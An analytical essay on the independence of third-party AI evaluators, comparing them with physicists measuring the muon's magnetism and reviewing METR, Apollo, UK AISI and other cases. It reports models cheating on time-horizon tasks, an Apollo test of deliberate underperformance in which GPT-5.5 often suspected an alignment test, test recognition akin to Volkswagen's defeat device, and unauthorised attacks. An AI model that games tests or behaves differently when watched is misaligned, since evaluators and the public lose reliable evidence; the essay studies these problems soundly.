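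Frequent releases make this worse, because leading developers release a model about every two months and a yearly audit would happen only once every six releases. Kalkar and colleagues suggest starting with what an official can check now, such as expertise and conflicts of interest, and adding technical requirements as methods improve. They would also let evaluators conclude that there is not enough evidence, so that a company could not pass by withholding information.

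The objection about standards applies more to fixed test methods than to the choice of evaluator. An administrator can stop a company from choosing its own evaluator before the science of AI evaluation is settled, but it needs enough expertise to recognise a good plan and enough protection from politicians to accept an unwelcome result. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body overseeing evaluators could sit outside government for this reason, but a law would still have to require companies to pay and to give evaluators access.

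## Where AI evaluation resembles the scientific division and where it differs

Assigning evaluators to developers, as the economists in Gujarat assigned auditors to factories, would bring AI evaluation closer to the muon g-2 experiment. That experiment suggested five conditions for a measurement that can independently test a theory. AI evaluators meet some of them much better than others:

| Case | Access the developer can't refuse | Own question and method | Result fixed before the comparison | Freedom to publish | Others can repeat it |
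| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's time horizons | No: OpenAI supplied GPT-5.6 Sol before release | Yes: METR chose the tasks and scoring | Partly: it had a usual rule for cheating, but no blinding | Partly: OpenAI had to approve the text on Sol | Partly: the code is public, but most tasks are private |
| ARC-AGI-3 | No: OpenAI's servers run the model | Mostly: ARC Prize wrote the games but added a harness after OpenAI complained | Mostly: a formula sets the score | Mostly: no veto reported | Partly: the scored games are hidden |
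| FrontierMath | Partly: anyone can query a model on sale | Partly: OpenAI commissioned and owns most problems | Mostly: software marks the answers | Partly: Epoch AI can publish scores but not OpenAI's problems | Hardly: nearly all problems are secret |
| Apollo's tests for covert behaviour | No: Apollo had Astra for three days | Yes: Apollo chose the scenarios | No: it redefined deception in one test after seeing results | Partly: some findings appeared only in system cards | Hardly: others would need the same early checkpoints |
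| UK AISI's cyber tests | No: access is voluntary | Yes: the institute built the networks | Partly: it counts completed steps, but reports no blinding | Mostly: it published unfavourable results on Astra | Hardly: much of the work is private |
| METR on Anthropic's research speed | No: Anthropic supplied the scores | Partly: METR chose its methods, but Anthropic refused some data | No: METR had already read Anthropic's estimate | Partly: Anthropic removed most of the best evidence | Hardly: key scores are secret |
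| The Hugging Face investigation | No: OpenAI chose the data | Partly: OpenAI set the dates | No: OpenAI had already given its explanation | Partly: OpenAI could remove private information | No: OpenAI shut down the main model |

The ratings are an interpretation of the terms and methods that each organisation published, and none of the evaluators has rated itself this way.

Evaluators most resemble physicists in choosing their own questions and methods. They differ most in access, where only FrontierMath is rated even "partly". No case has an equivalent of Fermilab's hidden clock. Automatic scoring offers some of the same protection because it leaves analysts little to adjust after a run, but someone still has to choose the harness and the computing limits.

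The results still have some value despite these gaps. Several of these evaluators contradicted a developer while depending on it for access, which makes their criticism more credible. A favourable finding from an evaluator in that position is weaker evidence, because readers can't tell what the developer held back.

### The developer makes and sells the object

Physicists did not design the muon, whereas AI researchers produce the things they study. Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, treats this as a basic difference between AI and the natural sciences in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, noting that atoms, organisms and planets exist largely independently of the people who study them. Each generation of AI models has new abilities and new ways of failing, so researchers are always behind in explaining them.

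All muons are alike, so Fermilab could check Brookhaven's value with new muons years later. Results from AI evaluations are harder to compare because a developer can change a model while outsiders are testing it. OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final candidates for release, according to a company's reply in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). If two evaluators disagree about such a model, one may have made a mistake, or they may have tested different versions.

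In principle, AI experiments should be easier to repeat than experiments on muons. Mathematics and code fully specify a neural network, as Nguyen notes, and a developer can keep an exact copy indefinitely, whereas a muon decays in a tiny fraction of a second. So the main obstacle to repeating an AI evaluation is that the developer owns the model and can change it, withdraw it or refuse access.

The developer also has money at stake. A physicist may have built a career on a prediction, but the Theory Initiative has no product to sell. High scores attract customers for an AI company, but a high score on a dangerous ability can oblige it to take expensive precautions under its own safety policy, so it sometimes benefits from a low score. OpenAI advertised the higher of Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, while Anthropic told the public that its research speed-up was still below its safety threshold.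 Outsiders therefore can't correct for a company's interest by assuming that it always exaggerates its models' abilities.

Apollo Research warned in *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) that a decision not to release a model could cost a company so much that it might challenge the decision in court. Apollo did not think the evaluations of the time could withstand that scrutiny.

### Models can react to tests and train for them

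In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen cars changed how their engines ran during laboratory tests. On the road, they emitted about 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as US rules allowed. In *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (2024), Yarin Gal uses this case to argue that evaluators should always assume someone is trying to beat the test. Gal is a machine-learning professor at Oxford who helped set up what became the UK AI Security Institute.

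An AI model, unlike a muon, may be able to recognise that it is being tested. Volkswagen designed its cars to detect emissions tests, but a model may learn during training to recognise tests without anyone intending it. A developer can therefore be completely honest and still have a model that behaves differently when tested.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes an experiment in which Apollo gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might block its release or lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, so it did not seem to be underperforming on purpose. But its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of suspecting an alignment test in 52% of these runs, and in none of the comparison runs. Apollo needed to give the model an incentive to underperform, but that incentive apparently also made it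 suspect a test. The correct answers could mean that GPT-5.5 has no inclination to underperform, or that it recognised the test.

Publishing a test creates a different problem, because developers can then train their next models to do well on it. Physicists can publish a measurement of the muon's magnetism without changing the magnetism itself. Nguyen notes that AI researchers use the same scores to judge models and to improve them, a cycle with no close equivalent in physics or medicine.

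Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, explain in statistical terms why this matters. A model's measured error on a test of n questions is

R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to question i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ is the penalty for any difference between them. But people usually want to know R(f), the model's average error on all questions of that kind. The measured error is a good estimate of R(f) if there are enough questions and they are independent of the model and drawn independently at random from the same population.

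Training on the questions breaks the first condition, and choosing a model by its score can break it too. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each of which would get half of all such questions right. On a 100-question test, chance moves each score by about five points. If the versions' scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will typically score about 59%, although it is no better than the others. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that reusing a test does not always ruin it, but evaluators may need many more questions to get a reliable result.

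The American defence research agency DARPA adopted hidden test questions as a standard in the late 1980s, after researchers had promised far more than they delivered. But Gal notes that competitors can adapt to a hidden test just by learning whether their last change raised their score. An evaluator should therefore also limit how often a developer sees its results. Epoch AI could not limit OpenAI's access to results on the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI owned.

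### Outsiders rarely have the data for a rival theory

Any group with enough skill and computing power could predict the muon's anomaly from published data or its own calculations, and when two methods disagreed, the dispute was public.

Testing a theory of why an AI model behaves as it does requires different evidence, such as the training data, the rewards used in training and results from earlier versions. Developers hold nearly all of this. When the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra completed unauthorised attacks more often than Sol, the institute had little chance of finding out whether a change in training was responsible.

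The developer's account is also harder to test than a physical theory because it contains few numerical predictions. Nguyen finds that successful results in AI usually come from exploration and seldom from confirming a prediction. One exception is scaling laws, which predict a model's error at the end of training from its size, data and computing power. Developers do not usually say in advance how often a model will misbehave in an outsider's test. If they did, readers could count how often the developers were wrong. The Theory Initiative risked being proved wrong when it posted its prediction six days before Fermilab's announcement.

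Outsiders can still build modest theories. METR's trend in time horizons predicts what later models will be able to do, and its investigators proposed a different motive for the attack on Hugging Face, though they used data that OpenAI supplied. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that publishing results for each question would make it easier to check what a test measures. An outsider could then see, for example, whether a higher score came from general improvement or from gains on one kind of question. For hidden tests, the evaluator would have to publish the results without revealing the questions.

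### The argument for separate measurement

Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, has criticised the practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*). The case for having someone else do the measuring can be set out like this:

1. Developers have reasons to favour some results over others.
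2. Analysts' choices can change the results.
3. People tend to make choices that favour the result they want, even when they are honest.
4. Therefore people without the developer's interests should do the measuring.

The first premise is hard to deny, and the evidence for the second is strong. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the model's raw successes implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after people reviewed the runs and METR stopped counting those in which the model had cheated. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute improved performance on a simulated network by up to 59% by raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million. Apollo cites research in which small changes to the format of a prompt moved the accuracy of some older models by as much as 76 percentage points.

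No experiment seems to have tested the third premise on AI evaluators. The best evidence comes from other fields, especially the audits in Gujarat, where the same firms reported more honestly under the new rules. Physicists also take the danger seriously, as Fermilab's hidden clock shows.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because there are other ways to stop wishes from affecting results. A developer could set its scoring rules before a test and have its staff grade transcripts without knowing which model produced them. This would reduce bias, and outside evaluators should do it too. The best reasons for involving outsiders are that, even with these measures, the public would have to trust that the company had followed its own procedure, and the company could still decide which tests to run and which results to publish.

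Outsiders also need some separation among themselves. Gal recommends that different people do two of the jobs involved in testing whether people could misuse a model. A designer creates the measure of risk and tries to remove its flaws, such as counting harmless answers as dangerous. An attacker looks for the prompts that make the model behave as dangerously as possible. For a given set of prompts, the designer's corrections tend to lower the measured risk, while the attacker's discoveries raise it. Someone doing both jobs might attack too gently to protect a favourite measure, or leave flaws in place because they make the attack look impressive.

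Even a good attacker finds only a lower limit on how badly a model can behave, because someone else might find a prompt that produces worse behavior. In the muon measurement, by contrast, the uncertainty extends in both directions and physicists can estimate its size.

### Does good measurement need the developer's knowledge?

The main practical objection to separation is that outsiders may not know how to get a model to perform at its best. The Frontier Model Forum says a company's teams have deep knowledge of their systems. OpenAI gives the example of GPT-5.5, which performed better on the company's simulated networks when the harness condensed its earlier work instead of losing it. An evaluator who didn't know this could have understated how dangerous the model was.

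*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives this objection some theoretical support. It argues that using the same procedure on two systems is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. If two models take the same test and one has trained on the answers, the comparison is unfair even though the conditions are identical. Using a different harness for each model could be fairer than using a shared one if each harness brings out its model's best performance, but judging whether it does may require knowledge that only the developer has.

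This is a good reason for developers to share what they know, but not for them to control the test. OpenAI now gives evaluators advice on getting the best performance and asks them to run at least a baseline in its Codex harness. An evaluator should follow the advice, try its own methods as well and publish both results, because the developer's setup is not always the best one. For example, METR measured a much longer time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in METR's own harness than in Codex.

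An evaluator needs to know how a model works but should share less information in return, because a developer that knows the details of a test can train the model for it. Physicists did not need this precaution because the particles they studied, such as muons, cannot be trained.

To repeat a developer's test, an outsider may need a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that this is often difficult and may be infeasible where it would expose trade secrets. In such cases, an evaluator has to work inside the company or leave the developer's claim unconfirmed.

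### Can any test be free of theory?

A more philosophical objection is that evaluators can't simply measure, because every test depends on assumptions about what it measures. Freiesleben and Zezulka agree, and write the point as a formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

Drawing a conclusion from models' measured scores requires further assumptions, and broader conclusions require more of them. A score on FrontierMath shows how a model did on those problems. To conclude that the model could help mathematicians with new research, one must also assume that the problems resemble research in the ways that matter.

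Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend that researchers state the conclusion they want, list the assumptions behind it, look for evidence for and against each one, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. The procedure comes from psychological testing. Nobody can directly observe a person's intelligence or a model's reasoning ability, so a test of either can miss part of it or measure something irrelevant, such as how well a model copes with an unfamiliar harness.

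AI researchers often skip these steps. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers on tests of language models. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that more than half of the tests had a disputed definition of what they were measuring or no definition, and that slightly fewer than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

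The objection that tests depend on theory is correct, and it is more serious for AI than for the muon experiment, where physicists at least agreed on what the anomaly was. But the case for separation still holds, because a test can depend on theory without depending on the developer's theory, just as Fermilab's measurement did not assume the prediction it was testing.

AI evaluators sometimes have to assume part of what they are checking. For example, an evaluator looking for deception in a model's chain of thought may have to trust the developer's assurance about how the model was trained. If the assurance is false, the training could have caused both the deception and the failure to detect it. The evaluator can reduce this risk by using evidence that doesn't depend on the assurance, such as what the model did. The evaluator should also say which conclusions would fail if the assurance were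 false.

### Three kinds of independence

"Independent" can describe an evaluator's interests, methods or information. An evaluator is independent in its interests if it neither gains nor loses from a particular result. It is independent in its methods if it chooses the question, the test and the analysis. It is independent in its information if it can get evidence that the developer did not produce or select. These categories are a way to organise the cases, not an established standard.

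METR's May 2026 review of part of an Anthropic risk report shows that an evaluator can be financially independent of a developer but largely lack other kinds of independence. METR took no fee from Anthropic, which helped it criticise the report openly. But Anthropic framed the question and supplied the evidence, and METR needed evidence from outside the report to accept the company's conclusion.

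METR's later assessment of Anthropic's research speed used a more independent method, since METR did its own calculations, but most of the data still came from Anthropic. A researcher who tests a public model through an ordinary account may have no tie to the company and complete freedom over methods, but can learn almost nothing about how the company trained the model or monitors it.

Most proposed rules focus on evaluators' financial interests. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess. Because many experts own shares in AI companies, the proposal applies its strictest rule to lead auditors, who should hold no direct equity in the company they audit, while others on the team would have to disclose what they own. The AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence, and SecureBio says that in every assessment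 it follows principles that build on this standard.

Illinois's new law requires financially independent auditors. But under the text that Charnock and colleagues quote, large developers must "retain" a third party for the audit, which seems to let them choose their own auditor.

The three kinds of independence can also conflict. Evaluators who work inside a company gain information but usually give up some control over what they publish. Organisations could reasonably make different choices, as long as readers know which kind each one has given up.

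### Calls for a science of evaluations

Researchers have been asking for more rigorous AI evaluation since at least January 2024, when Apollo compared the field with early aviation. In Apollo's account, pilots in the early 1900s mainly tried to keep their aircraft in the air, common norms emerged between about 1920 and 1950, and detailed, enforced safety rules followed after about 1960. Apollo thought AI evaluation was still at the first stage and should become "ready for law" only once experts agreed on methods and on what each result should lead to. American states have since passed audit laws without waiting for that agreement.

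Apollo also suggested borrowing a standard from physics, where researchers sometimes require a result five standard deviations from what chance would produce. This would help with small samples, such as the institute's ten attempts at a simulated attack, but it would not settle the hardest disputes. The fall in falsified data from Sol to Astra easily meets that standard if Apollo's runs were independent, but people still disagree about whether Astra is more honest or better at recognising tests. For that dispute, Apollo's other question, whether evaluators are measuring the right quantity, matters more.

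*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the field has little metrology, the science of units, calibration and measurement error. The lack of agreed units is one reason METR could not determine Anthropic's speed-up more precisely.

Evaluators do not share a vocabulary. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 125 papers and found six broad approaches, often developed in isolation. It notes that developers and regulators use "capability evaluation" to mean testing whether a model is safe to release, while businesses use it to mean testing whether a model can do a job. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says the field has virtually no established standards of best practice and proposes some for randomised trials, which can measure how much AI changes what people achieve.

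These proposals mostly concern how to measure. Gal also discusses who should do the measuring, as do Brundage and colleagues. None of these works compares AI evaluation with the division between experimenters and theorists in physics as the table above does. Better methods alone would not create that division, since a company could follow every statistical rule and still be the only one able to test its model.

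Governments could help with both problems. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of public AI institutes that began in November 2024. It has since dropped "safety" from its name and refocused on the science of evaluation, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Its members could run the same test on the same checkpoint and look for differences in the results, much as the Fermilab and J-PARC teams compared their magnetic probes. For an unreleased model, the developer would first have to give them all access.
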